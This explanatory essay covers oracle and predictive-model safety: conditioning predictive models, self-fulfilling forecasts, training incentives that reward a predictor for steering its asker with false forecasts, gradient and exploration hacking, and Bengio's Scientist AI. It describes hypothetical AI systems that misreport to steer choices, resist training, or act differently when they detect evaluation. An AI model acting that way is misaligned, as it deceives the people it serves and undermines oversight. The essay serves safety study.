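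The oracle may well have worked out the difference to make its prediction, but the score doesn't reward it for reporting it. AI safety researchers call the problem of getting a system to report such facts *eliciting latent knowledge*. Hudson explicitly set this problem aside when he argued that having a person read the forecasts and choose is safer than choosing by a utility function.

The company can narrow the gap by asking the oracle what an independent inspector would find on opening the turbines. It would have to send the inspector at least sometimes to test the answers. This works only for facts that some feasible inspection would reveal. If an action would corrupt every instrument and inspector the company could use, the company could not distinguish it from a success by asking about future observations.

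### Who writes the menu

The schemes for honest forecasting take the menu of actions as given, but whoever writes the menu can influence the choice without making any forecast. In the running example, a single oracle expects a better score if the asker takes B, the worse action. If the oracle also drafts the menu, it can leave out A, and the asker will take B after reading an honest forecast of 25%. Scoring two predictors against each other removes their reason to do this, but it gives them no reason to add a good action that somebody else left out.

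Someone who writes a proposal can also combine several things in one option. Suppose a reform would raise a company's value by 5%, and the writer attaches a payment to himself worth 3% of the company. The honest forecast is that the package would raise the value by 2% and rejecting it would change nothing, so the asker accepts under the max rule. The reform without the payment would have been better, but it wasn't one of the options.

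Organisations that let anyone submit proposals are especially exposed to this. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* examines cryptocurrency projects that adopt a proposal if traders expect it to raise the price of the project's token. It describes ways for a proposal's author to make adoption look better than rejection without creating matching value for token holders. It concludes that such a system can't be both secure and fully automatic, because somebody has to review proposals before they go to traders.

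A reviewer can remove a payment attached to a reform and ask for a forecast of the reform alone. Letting rivals submit amended versions would also remove the payment, since the reform would have a better forecast without it. Both remedies depend on somebody noticing the missing option, and an asker that relies on a far more capable system to think of the options may have no one who can.

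## The conditioning predictive models agenda

An asker who can't think of good actions to ask about could try describing what it would see if somebody had already solved its problem, and letting the predictor fill in the solution. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) developed this idea for language models in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Their main example was research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Treutlein and Hudson were co-authors, and Hudson's zero-sum proposal grew out of this work.

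The agenda began with a narrower question from Hubinger, which Adam Jermyn took up in *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022). If a prompt makes a language model imitate an apparently well-behaved AI agent called Alice, could changing the prompt reveal whether Alice is deceptive? The new prompt might add that DeepMind has perfect tools for detecting deception and offers a prize to any deceptive system that confesses first.

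A predictor forecasts only what cameras and other sensors will show, so Hubinger and colleagues didn't want to use it to pick actions directly. They looked for uses that would be safe even if nobody can extract the other information it contains.

### Conditioning on what somebody would see

A language model learns by predicting text that its developers have collected, mostly from the internet. Hubinger and colleagues compare the collection procedure to a camera pointed at the world. To predict what the camera will show, the model needs some understanding of who writes text, why, and how it ends up online. The model then uses a prompt as evidence to infer what sort of world would contain that text, and continues the text accordingly.

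The asker can therefore condition only on observations, using what the paper calls *observation conditionals*. For example, it can specify that a camera shows a diamond in a vault, but not that the diamond is there.

Small changes in the observation can change the model's prediction. When the authors gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they labelled the same title a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. The label changed the kind of document the model predicted, but the authors couldn't tell whether the introduction was the model's best attempt at the problem.

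*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger, 2022) describes a more elaborate condition. The asker writes a prompt containing fake press statements, news articles and research papers from a world that has agreed to cooperate on alignment, and ends it with the title *Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030*. The model then writes the overview, which describes research that nobody has done.

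This differs from conditioning on the asker's own action. Suppose a foundation asks what such an overview would report if the foundation paid for a new research institute. An honest answer describes what the institute would probably achieve, which may be very little. The foundation can make the condition true by paying, and can later check the forecast. If it instead conditions on an overview that reports a solution, the answer describes a world in which things went well for whatever reason, perhaps a lucky idea or a problem that was easier than it looked.

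Conditioning on an outcome also carries information about the past. In the paper's example, learning that somebody will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow strongly implies that the treasure is already there. A forecast conditional on finding treasure therefore suggests where it would be, but to decide whether to dig, the asker would get more help from a forecast conditional on digging.

The oracle isn't given a list of actions to compare, so it can't steer a choice between them. But nobody can score its answer, because the world it describes never comes about. The agenda relies on the model having learned to predict faithfully during training and continuing to do so where nobody can check.

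Even a faithful predictor may misread the condition. A model trained only on past text may treat a future date as a sign of fiction. "Conditioning Predictive Models" reports informal tests in which an OpenAI model often judged newspaper extracts dated after 2022 to be fake but accepted the same extracts with earlier dates. The evidence was messy, since the model also accepted an article about snow in New York in July. The paper suggests labelling every training document with its real date and web address, or training on documents in chronological order.

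### When a dangerous AI is the likeliest author

The more impressive the text an asker requests, the more the model has to explain how anybody came to write it. Suppose the asker conditions on a paper, published next year, that claims to solve alignment. It then adds corroboration: the paper didn't appear on April Fools' Day, independent experts have analysed it in detail, and well-known researchers have signed statements that it works. With invented but simple figures, the model's beliefs might change like this:

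| Explanation | Before any condition | Given the paper | Given the corroboration too |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joke or a false claim | 2% | 94.8% | 0.3% |
| People solved the problem | 0.1% | 4.7% | 83% |
| A malign AI wrote it to manipulate readers | 0.01% | 0.5% | 17% |

The example assumes that this corroboration would appear half the time for a real solution, one time in 10,000 for a joke or false claim, and every time for a malign superintelligence, which could arrange it. Conditioning on the corroboration nearly rules out a joke or false claim, but it makes a malign superintelligence far more likely.

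Hubinger and colleagues regard this as the agenda's main danger. If the model predicts that a malign superintelligence probably wrote the text, it will imitate what such an AI would write. This can be harmful even if the model isn't superintelligent, just as it would be harmful to take advice from a human researcher doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence.

The problem grows as AI systems improve. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game was almost certainly played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. "Conditioning Predictive Models" reports an early sign of language models inferring that an AI wrote a text. When asked to predict the author of a bland article it had written about the future of AI, GPT-3.5 answered "an AI writer".

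The danger is greater when the condition is less likely. Let $c$ be the probability that the condition occurs in a world without a malign superintelligence. If such an AI would almost certainly make the condition occur, conditioning on it multiplies the odds that one exists by about $1/c$. For example, if $c$ is 0.01, the odds are multiplied by about 100.

The authors consider several ways to keep those odds low:

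- **Conditioning on fewer AIs.** The asker could describe a world where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or where alignment researchers have survived a nuclear war. But an existing superintelligence could fake the evidence of either. If the model gives the war a 2% chance, mentioning it can multiply the odds of a hidden superintelligence by 50.
- **Using older or cleaner data.** A model trained only on text from before powerful AI would think a hidden superintelligence less likely, but it would know less. Developers could also remove AI-written text, so that the model learns never to predict any. This fails if some slips through, or if an AI could persuade people to write what it wants.
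- **Conditioning on safe AIs.** The asker could specify that all major developers use a reliable alignment method. It would first have to know of one.
- **Splitting the work.** Many short predictions leave less time for a dangerous AI to appear in each predicted world. But if each run has an independent 1% chance of imitating one, a hundred runs have a 63% chance of doing so at least once.
- **Asking for less.** The asker could try a series of increasingly unlikely conditions and stop once the output no longer improves.

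The hundred runs carry less combined risk if the uncertainty is the asker's rather than the model's. If the model can already predict accurately whether dangerous AIs are likely, the runs may all be safe or all be unsafe, so running more of them adds little risk.

The asker can't get around the limit on each run by feeding one run's research into the next, because a year of research appearing overnight is very unlikely. Jermyn was pretty concerned about this in the discussion of his follow-up, *conditioning generative models with restrictions*. Letting the model predict its own output would provide an innocent explanation for the research, but could also lead to self-fulfilling predictions. If the model isn't allowed to do so, the most likely explanation is a malicious AI.

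None of these remedies works for arbitrarily difficult requests. If no conceivable group of people could have produced a text, a good predictor will attribute it to an AI. "Conditioning Predictive Models" acknowledges this limit and expresses the hope that work within it would be enough to help align the next, more capable systems.

### Predictions about a world with predictors in it

A condition may also lead the model to predict a world where people read predictions, including its own. A forecast can then be self-fulfilling, as with the newspaper's bank run. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model forecasts that a share price will fall. Each trader who reads the forecast does better by selling, although all of them would prefer the price to rise.

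Training on past text doesn't settle whether the model will take into account how its predictions affect the world, because its predictions never influenced that text. If it does, and picks the prediction that will prove most accurate, it will favor predictions that lead to more predictable worlds. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that live people are harder to predict than dead ones. Refusing to act on alarming forecasts offers only partial protection, because the model would then favor predictable futures that look good to the reader.

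"Conditioning Predictive Models" bases its remedies on a counterfactual oracle. The asker promises to ignore the answer if a random number generator gives a certain result, then asks for a prediction conditional on that result. This stops the answer from influencing the asker. But other AI systems in the predicted world might work out what the answer would have been and act on it. The model may also assign significant probability to someone having tampered with the generator.

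"Conditioning Predictive Models" concludes that the condition probably has to exclude every powerful AI. A condition that strict is less likely to hold, which increases the risk that the model will imitate a hidden superintelligence. Predicting only the past avoids some of the difficulty, because the model's output can't change the past. But a model that knows it exists may still predict only histories that lead to its own creation.

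Another hazard is what the paper calls *anthropic capture*. The model's predictions might account for the possibility that its training data come from a simulation. A future malign AI could make this more likely by running many simulations of the model to influence its predictions. The model might then predict whatever the simulation's operators would show it next, such as a sudden change to the world.

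No prompt can rule out that the model's data comes from a simulation, because anything the asker describes could also be simulated. The authors want a model that takes its "camera" to be a particular physical process, such as the collection of certain websites between certain dates. A model that instead considers every possible source of its data will include simulated ones. They doubt that developers could be confident they had the first kind of model without tools for inspecting its internal workings. Lucassen and Hubinger assume this problem does not arise so that they can study the others.

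### Choosing a plan by conditioning on its success

Under the agenda, the asker chooses a plan by weighing three risks. *Timeout risk* is the chance that somebody builds a disastrous AI before anyone has a working alignment method. *Downside risk* is the chance that the asker's own attempt to prevent such a disaster causes one. *Simulation risk* is the chance that a prediction imitates a manipulative superintelligence.

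Success requires avoiding all three risks (timeout, simulation and downside), so moving some probability from a large risk to a small one raises the chance of success. Suppose timeout risk is 60%, simulation risk is zero, and downside risk is negligible, so the chance of success is 40%. Moving 20 percentage points from timeout to simulation raises it to 60% × 80%, or 48%. The best split is 30 points each, which gives 49%.

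Faster research can justify a large simulation risk. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* gives a toy example in which an alignment solution is expected in 35 years and human-level AI in 25, each with a standard deviation of five years. If the two dates are independent, the solution arrives first only about 8% of the time. Predictions that saved ten years of research would raise this to 50%, so they would be worth using at any simulation risk below about 84%.

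Having found a plan, the asker can carry it out, or condition on its success and copy the solution from the predicted text. Let $c$ again be the plan's chance of success without a malign superintelligence, and let $m$ be the chance, according to the predictor, that such an AI already exists. A malign AI would fake success with near certainty. The chance that the predicted success is genuine is therefore

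$$\frac{(1-m)\,c}{(1-m)\,c+m}.$$

If a genuine solution guarantees success, this is also the asker's chance of succeeding by prediction. The table compares it with the chance of succeeding by carrying out the plan.

| Predictor's probability that a malign superintelligence exists | Plan with a 1% chance | Plan with a 10% chance | Plan with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
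| 1% | 49.7% | 90.8% | 98.0% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 47.4% | 81.8% |
| 30% | 2.3% | 18.9% | 53.8% |
| 50% | 0.99% | 9.1% | 33.3% |
| 70% | 0.4% | 4.1% | 17.6% |

For an unlikely plan, conditioning multiplies the chance of success by roughly $(1-m)/m$. That is a factor of nine if $m$ is 10%, but at 50% the advantage is gone. In general, conditioning beats carrying out the plan only if

$$m<\frac{1-c}{2-c},$$

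which is always below 50%. For a plan with an even chance of working, $m$ must be below a third, and for one with a 90% chance, below about 9%.

Lucassen and Hubinger compare the options only in the case where no superintelligence already exists in the real world, because they reason that if one does, the asker has lost whichever option it picks. The possible superintelligence therefore counts against the prediction but not against the real plan, which looks unfair. If none exists, a predictor with good information about the real world might give a low $m$, but one that sees only the internet may remain unsure.

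The assumptions make the percentages too high in one respect, because a genuine paper could contain a mistake or the predictor could write a poor version of it. They make the percentages too low in another if a malign AI couldn't guess exactly what the asker would condition on.

Jermyn suggested exploiting this last point by choosing at random among several conditions. Suppose that four mutually exclusive events would each help and each have a 1/8 chance. If the AI can foresee which one the asker will condition on, conditioning multiplies the odds of manipulation by eight. If the asker picks one at random, the AI guesses right only a quarter of the time, so the factor falls to two. Lucassen replied that the asker could get the same factor by conditioning on "one of the four happens", which has a 50% chance. They concluded that the asker should use the least specific condition that still serves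 the purpose, though Lucassen wanted a proof before giving up on randomizing.

Dividing a plan into steps can raise or lower its chance of success. Suppose $m$ is 10% and the plan has an easy step with a 90% chance of success and a hard one with a 10% chance. Carrying out the easy step and predicting the hard one succeeds about 43% of the time, while predicting both together succeeds about 45% of the time. If the two steps have a 1% chance each, predicting them separately is better, at 0.7% against 0.09%, though both chances are very low.

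The formula omits one advantage of prediction, which is that somebody in the predicted world only has to write the solution down. A nuclear war that leaves a few researchers at work could therefore be a useful condition, even though it would be a terrible plan. But the asker can copy only text from the predicted world, so if a plan's value lies in winning a political agreement, predicting that agreement won't bring it about.

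Hubinger and colleagues also discuss using a predictor to compare actions directly. They would trust a forecast that releasing some AI system will ruin the world, but not a forecast that all will be well, since a hostile AI could make things look fine. They think forecasts covering a few days might be safe enough to compare many arguments and find the one most likely to persuade rival developers to slow down. But this applies the max rule to a very large set of options. A predictor that maximized its score could steer the choice, and even with an honest predictor, the search might select arguments that persuade people of something false. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge the second danger and advise first checking that the claim is true.

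Even if one user is careful, others may have such a predictor too. Trying a new prompt takes far fewer resources than training a model, so a rival or a curious employee could choose conditions recklessly. In their post, Lucassen and Hubinger leave open whether the strategy is worth planning at all, since someone else might cause a disaster first.

### Reinforcement learning and the agenda in 2026

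All of this assumes that training produces a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues thought this plausible for models trained only to predict text, partly because prediction is a simple goal. They were less sure about *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which developers adjust a model to produce answers people rate highly. The *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* is that the adjusted model is still a predictor, with a condition such as "the next reply is helpful" built in.

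A result by Tomek Korbak and Ethan Perez gives the hypothesis some support. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original model. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the original probability of text $x$, $r(x)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, ideal training gives

$$\pi(x)\propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a rater thinks that text $x$ has a probability $q(x)$ of meeting some condition, and the reward is $\ln q(x)$. With $\beta=1$, the new probability of $x$ is proportional to $\pi_0(x)\,q(x)$, as Bayes' rule gives when conditioning on the rater's judgement. If the original model gives one reply a 1% chance and another 10%, and the rater gives them 90% and 3% chances of meeting the condition, the first reply becomes three times as likely as the second.

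Real training only approximates this ideal, and with no penalty the model produces whatever earns the most reward. The correspondence also doesn't determine which condition the model ends up with. A reward for helpfulness fits "this is a helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" equally well. If the hypothesis is false, carefully chosen conditions lose their purpose, because an agent with its own objective will keep pursuing it even when a prompt describes a world without AI.

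The assumption is harder to defend in 2026 than it was in 2023. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argued that most of the computation in training went into learning to predict text, and that later training mainly drew out abilities the model already had. Leading models now go through heavy reinforcement learning and carry out long tasks as agents, whereas the agenda ruled out turning the predictor into an agent. Developers also train them to present themselves as AI systems, although the paper called it highly unsafe to ask a predictor what an AI would say and proposed predicting people instead.

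Some later evidence suggests that the original training still matters. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the text about AI in a model's original training data affects how well aligned the model is, and that later training weakens this effect without removing it. In Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview, the researcher Owain Evans guesses that most sophisticated agency in current models operates through personas, the characters a model plays. He thinks further training sometimes changes which character the model plays, even when every training example looks harmless.

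This fits a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which a trained model still resembles a predictor playing a part, but it doesn't restore the agenda's safeguards. A model playing an AI agent that acts in the real world is doing what the careful conditions were supposed to prevent. If harmless-looking examples can change the character, developers may not know which one the model is playing.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, Hubinger has since written that most current language models seem to him pretty well aligned, though with some issues. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he agrees with the researcher Jan Leike that the crucial difficulty will be overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody has yet had to do. Hubinger and his co-authors did not intend conditioning to solve that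 problem, since they expected it to stop being safe beyond what people could achieve themselves.

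## Whether training produces a predictor that steers

The theorems on steering assume an oracle that picks the report with the highest expected score. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its internal settings, its *weights*, to improve its score on the training questions, rather than by programming in the theorems' rule. The trained network may report what it believes, or it may choose its reports for their expected score.

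Training doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of predictor if their answers can't affect anyone's choice. Suppose developers train a network on records of companies that chose between solar and wind years ago. The companies have already invested, so a false forecast for solar can't move any of them to wind and only lowers the network's score. Steering therefore can't raise the score, whichever training method the developers use. It can do so only if the developers train on live questions, where an asker reads the forecasts before acting.

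### The part of the gradient that rewards steering

The *gradient* measures how much the score would change after a small change to each weight. Using the earlier notation, let $s_a$ be the expected score of the forecast for action $a$ if the asker takes that action. The predictor's overall expected score is

$$J=\sum_a R(P,a)\,s_a .$$

A small change to a weight $\theta$ changes the forecasts. This can change both the score on each action and the probability that the asker takes it, so

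$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\underbrace{\sum_a R(P,a)\,\frac{ds_a}{d\theta}}_{\text{accuracy}}+\underbrace{\sum_a s_a\,\frac{dR(P,a)}{d\theta}}_{\text{influence}} .$$

The accuracy term rewards better forecasts for the actions the asker takes, while the influence term rewards forecasts that make the asker more likely to take actions with high expected scores.

In the running example, A has a 50% chance of success and B has a 25% chance. When the predictor reports honestly, the accuracy term is zero, because no small change to a true forecast improves its expected score. But the influence term is not zero, because B's expected logarithmic score (−0.562) is higher than A's (−0.693). Each percentage point of the asker's choice probability that moves from A to B adds about 0.0013 to the overall expected score. If the asker chooses partly at random and favors higher forecasts, training on the whole gradient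 will lower the forecast for A and raise the forecast for B, even if the predictor starts out honest.

Developers can block the influence term by having the training software treat $R(P,a)$ as a constant, a technique called a *stop-gradient*. Standard training on observed outcomes does this automatically. Once the asker has acted, the software calculates how a slightly different forecast for that action would have scored against the outcome that occurred. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a different forecast might have led to a different action.

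Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, worked this out for a single forecast that influences its own outcome. If reporting $p$ makes the true probability $f(p)$, the blocked gradient under the logarithmic rule is

$$\frac{f(p)-p}{p(1-p)} .$$

This is zero only when $f(p)=p$, meaning the forecast is correct once published. Without the block, the gradient also contains the influence term $f'(p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In the bank-run example, that term is about 1.4 at the honest forecast of 90%, so training on the whole gradient would push the forecast up towards the exaggerated 97%.

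Reinforcement learning brings the influence term back. It usually has the model try varied answers, then makes the higher-scoring ones more common. Suppose that a model usually reports 50% for A but occasionally reports 20%, and that the asker follows the max rule. The 20% answers lead the asker to choose B and score better on average, so the model learns to give them more often. This requires no planning or understanding of why it works, and the max rule doesn't prevent it.

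| Training | Can an answer change the action? | Does training reward influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, on past decisions | No | No |
| Standard gradient descent on the outcomes of live decisions | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning on live decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping whichever model scores best on live decisions | Yes | Yes |

Reinforcement learning is therefore not dangerous in this respect if developers use only questions about the past. For example, a language model rewarded for forecasting past elections can't change who won.

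### What blocking leaves in place

Even when training doesn't reward influence, a predictor can end up with forecasts that lead the asker to the worse action. Suppose that in the running example, with the max rule and the blocked gradient, an untrained network forecasts 20% for A and 40% for B. The asker takes B, and training gradually lowers the forecast for B to the correct 25%. Since the asker never takes A, the forecast for A stays at 20%, and the asker keeps choosing B.

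If the network had started at 30% for A and 40% for B, B's forecast would have fallen below 30%. The asker would then have switched to A, and training would have raised A's forecast to 50%.

The bank-run forecast also depends on its starting point. With the blocked gradient, a forecast that starts between 10% and 60% falls to 10%, and one that starts between 60% and 90% rises to 90%, so an arbitrary starting value can decide whether the bank fails. Treutlein and Hudson still prefer this to training on the whole gradient, because the final forecast is honest and the predictor hasn't chosen it to serve a goal.

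### Four routes to influence

Developers can leave the influence term out of training and still get a predictor that exploits its influence. Hudson lists four ways this could happen: the model searches for high-scoring answers, something selects among models, behavior learned on past data generalises badly to live use, or developers train by a method other than gradient descent.

A network might learn to search over possible answers, or developers might add a search. For example, a system could draft a hundred tables of forecasts, estimate the score each would receive, and submit the one with the highest estimate. If its estimates take the asker's reaction into account, it will submit a table that understates A. Blocking the gradient during training does not prevent this, because the search happens when the system answers.

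Ordinary quality control can select for a predictor that steers. Suppose a developer has two versions of a predictor, one honest and one that steers, and tries each on 100 decisions like the running example. The steering version will have the higher total logarithmic score more than 99% of the time, so a developer who keeps the version with the higher score will almost certainly keep the one that steers. Competition between companies could have the same effect if customers buy whichever predictor has the best record.

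Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this kind of selection on very simple learners. In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the right prediction for both was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one, the other would be exactly zero on the next step, and so easy to predict. Learners trained by plain gradient descent almost never exploited this.

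The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The score stayed the same, but many learners now made the false prediction. This happened more with large populations and frequent replacement, because a large population is more likely to contain a learner that exploits the loophole by chance, and replacement copies that learner.

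A second test shows that a method other than gradient descent can reward influence. The learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous choice. Defecting raised its immediate reward by half a point and lowered its reward in the next round by a full point. The learner's objective was to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should have defected. But when trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, it cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

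Krueger and colleagues trace this to a correlation. The learner usually repeated its last choice, so cooperation mostly followed cooperation and scored zero, while defection mostly followed defection and lost half a point. Cooperation therefore looked better, although the learner was supposed to ignore later rounds. Treutlein and Hudson point out that Q-learning would be a problem for a forecaster too. If the forecaster recorded the average score that followed each report, the report with the highest average would be the one that made best use of its influence.

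In a third experiment, a small network recommended news articles to simulated users. The simulation assumed that reading an article increased a user's interest in its topic and that users left if they disliked their recommendations. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the network more accurate than plain training did and changed the users more. At equal accuracy, it changed them more only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that weak learners fail to exploit opportunities to influence users that stronger learners do exploit.

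Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which repeatedly moves learners between copies of the environment, so that if one learner accepts a loss to make the future easier, another benefits. It worked well in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation. It wouldn't help against steering, because a predictor that gets B chosen receives the better score on the same question. Because that gain is immediate, steering may be easier to learn than the behavior in these tests, which requires a learner to accept a loss now for a gain later.

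### From past data to live decisions

Training on past data avoids rewarding influence, but it doesn't determine what the predictor will do once its answers have influence. The rules "report what you believe" and "give the answer with the highest expected score" produce the same answers on every historical question. They differ only when someone acts on the forecasts, and the training data contain no such cases. Hudson and Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, call a predictor *consequence-blind* if it ignores the effects of its answers when choosing what to answer, and *consequence-aware* if it takes those effects into account.

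They think complete consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that would make it more likely. They are more hopeful that a predictor will treat each question separately and not sacrifice accuracy on one to make the next easier. Treating questions separately would prevent the kind of behavior Krueger and colleagues found, but it would not prevent steering, because a lie about A benefits the predictor within a single question.

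One could test a language model for steering directly. The tester would ask for forecasts about urns with known contents and tell the model that its score depends on accuracy. In half of the trials, the tester would say that somebody has already chosen an urn, and in the other half, that the choice will follow the forecasts. A model is steering if it understates the less predictable urn only when its forecasts can affect the choice. The existing experiments are further from real use. Krueger and colleagues used learners with very few parameters, and Hudson's toy network learned to steer because he deliberately included the influence term in its training.

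If a predictor does maximize its score, its errors could be substantial. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random situations in which a forecast over five outcomes changed the outcomes' probabilities, and calculated the best-scoring report in each under the quadratic rule. In the 948 cases where the calculation finished in time, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the probabilities it brought about was 0.10, equivalent to wrongly moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The middle half of the errors fell between 0.04 and 0.14.

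These figures describe an ideal score maximizer, not a trained model. They also concern forecasts that the predictor knows someone will check, unlike a false forecast for an action the asker rejects.

For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that a specially designed scoring rule can make the errors as small as the asker likes, but it would be poor for training. Suppose changing the forecast by one percentage point can change the true probability by up to one point. To keep the error within one point, the rule would have to penalize small mistakes near 67% about 4,000 times as heavily as those near 50%, so a model trained on it might forecast badly near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the errors arbitrarily small.

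### Why training might correct the lies

There is good reason to doubt that a trained model would keep steering. Suppose the model reports 20% for action A when the true chance is 50%. On decisions where the asker takes A, its expected logarithmic score is −0.916, against −0.693 for reporting the truth. If training often includes such decisions, standard gradient descent will keep correcting the forecast, and the model would have to resist its training to go on misreporting.

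Researchers have named two ways a model could resist training. In *gradient hacking*, a model arranges its own computation so that training doesn't change its goal. In *exploration hacking*, a model in reinforcement learning avoids trying the answers that training would reward. Both require a model that understands its training and has a goal to preserve, which is much more than steering requires.

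The argument is strong for standard gradient descent, where nothing rewards misreporting and even occasional tests reduce it. It fails for reinforcement learning on live decisions with an ordinary score instead of the inverse-probability score. Understating A then earns the model a better score, even with occasional tests, so training reinforces the misreporting.

It is also limited to actions that the asker takes in training. If a model steers only when it recognizes that nobody will test the rejected action, training would never have penalized the steering, so the model wouldn't need to resist training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of AI systems that can tell when they are being evaluated and adjust their behavior. These reports aren't about forecasts, but they make it less safe to assume that a model treats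 tested and untested decisions alike.

### Predictors designed to ignore their influence

Developers could try to build a consequence-blind predictor rather than hope that training produces one. One such design, the counterfactual oracle, learns only from answers that nobody reads. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a practical weakness in this method. If an answer is hidden, the people who wanted it will probably rephrase the question and ask again. They then act on the new answer, so the hidden one is scored in a world that the oracle has influenced.

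Two such oracles can also undo each other's safeguards. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what prices would be if nobody read its own forecast but people still read the other's. If both give the same forecast, each is predicting what happens when people react to that number, so the only stable answers are self-fulfilling. The post suggests having each oracle instead predict what would happen if people read fixed numbers from a much simpler forecasting system. That gives a single answer, but someone has to choose the simpler system.

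The most developed proposal is *Scientist AI*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It separates a predictor, which only estimates probabilities, from any system that acts. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues sets out how training could keep the predictor indifferent to the effects of its answers:

1. Software converts the training documents into statements that are true or false. Most become records of what somebody said, such as "this company's website claimed in 2025 that solar is profitable". Only measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as direct facts.
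2. The predictor learns to estimate how likely any statement is, given all of this evidence. It has to treat "solar is profitable" as one possible explanation of why people claimed it, so that it doesn't just learn to imitate them.
3. The data stay fixed throughout training. Nothing that happens because of the predictor's answers can affect its weights, or influence which version the developers keep.
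4. Separate code decides what to do with the predictions. It withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too far.

Bengio and colleagues call training of this kind *consequence-invariant*. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers. In the bank-run example, it could report that publishing 10% would lead to a 10% chance of a run and publishing 90% to a 90% chance. The separate code would then choose which number to publish, using a rule that people can inspect. *AI Safety* (2026), which combines the predictor with independent checks, gives the example of an AI agent proposing a software patch. The predictor judges whether the patch is safe, and receives no reward if the agent installs it.

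The design would need a new kind of model. Bengio and colleagues don't start from an existing language model. They specify what the conversion of documents must achieve, but they don't give a finished method for it.

Training on fixed data keeps selection from favoring predictors that steer, and it rules out reinforcement learning on live decisions. It doesn't by itself prevent a network from learning an internal search or from behaving differently in live use. Bengio and colleagues address these dangers with a probabilistic argument. They group all possible predictors by how well each fits the training data. If $r$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and training multiplies that share by at most $c$, then the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most $c\times r$. As an invented example, if at most one in a billion predictors in any group is dangerous,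 and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common, the chance is at most one in a million.

They argue that $r$ is tiny because serious harm would require many false predictions that fit together, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. They argue that $c$ is small because nothing in training rewards the harm. The theorem depends on both claims.

### Scientist AI with a menu of actions

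If the method works as intended, a company can ask about solar and wind and get honest predictions for both. The predictor's training contains no influence term, so it doesn't reward steering the company toward the action with the more predictable result. The method doesn't require a rival predictor or random choices of action, and the company doesn't have to say which outcomes it wants.

The conditional probability that the company profits if it builds the wind farm is the chance that it builds and profits, divided by the chance that it builds. If the predictor is certain that the company won't build, this is zero divided by zero, and every forecast satisfies the training objective equally well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that a predictor with a hidden goal could use this freedom to influence events. If the company were choosing from a menu of actions,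 the predictor could steer it in the usual way, because a false forecast would itself ensure that the company rejects the wind farm.

The 2026 version learns models of cause and effect, which specify what an action would do even if nobody ever takes it, so the question about wind has an answer. But the data may contain little evidence about that answer. Suppose an action occurs in one of every million training cases, and the predictor forecasts a 75% chance of success when the truth is 25%. The error lowers its expected logarithmic score by about 0.55 when the action occurs, but by only about 0.0000006 averaged over all cases. Training will barely correct the error unless the predictor can infer the right answer from what it has learned about similar actions.

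The safety theorem gives little protection against this, because it covers only harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones. A predictor can steer a company from solar to wind with one moderate error, by reporting a 20% chance of success for solar instead of 50%. For a single choice like this, the company has to rely on the separate argument that the predictor will be accurate, and Bengio and colleagues make that argument only for the limit of infinite data and computation.

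Commercial use would give developers a reason to break the rule about fixed data, because companies normally judge a forecaster by its record, and a predictor that steers has a better one. To keep training consequence-invariant, a developer would have to ignore live accuracy when choosing which version to keep, even if customers were leaving for a rival whose forecasts came true more often.
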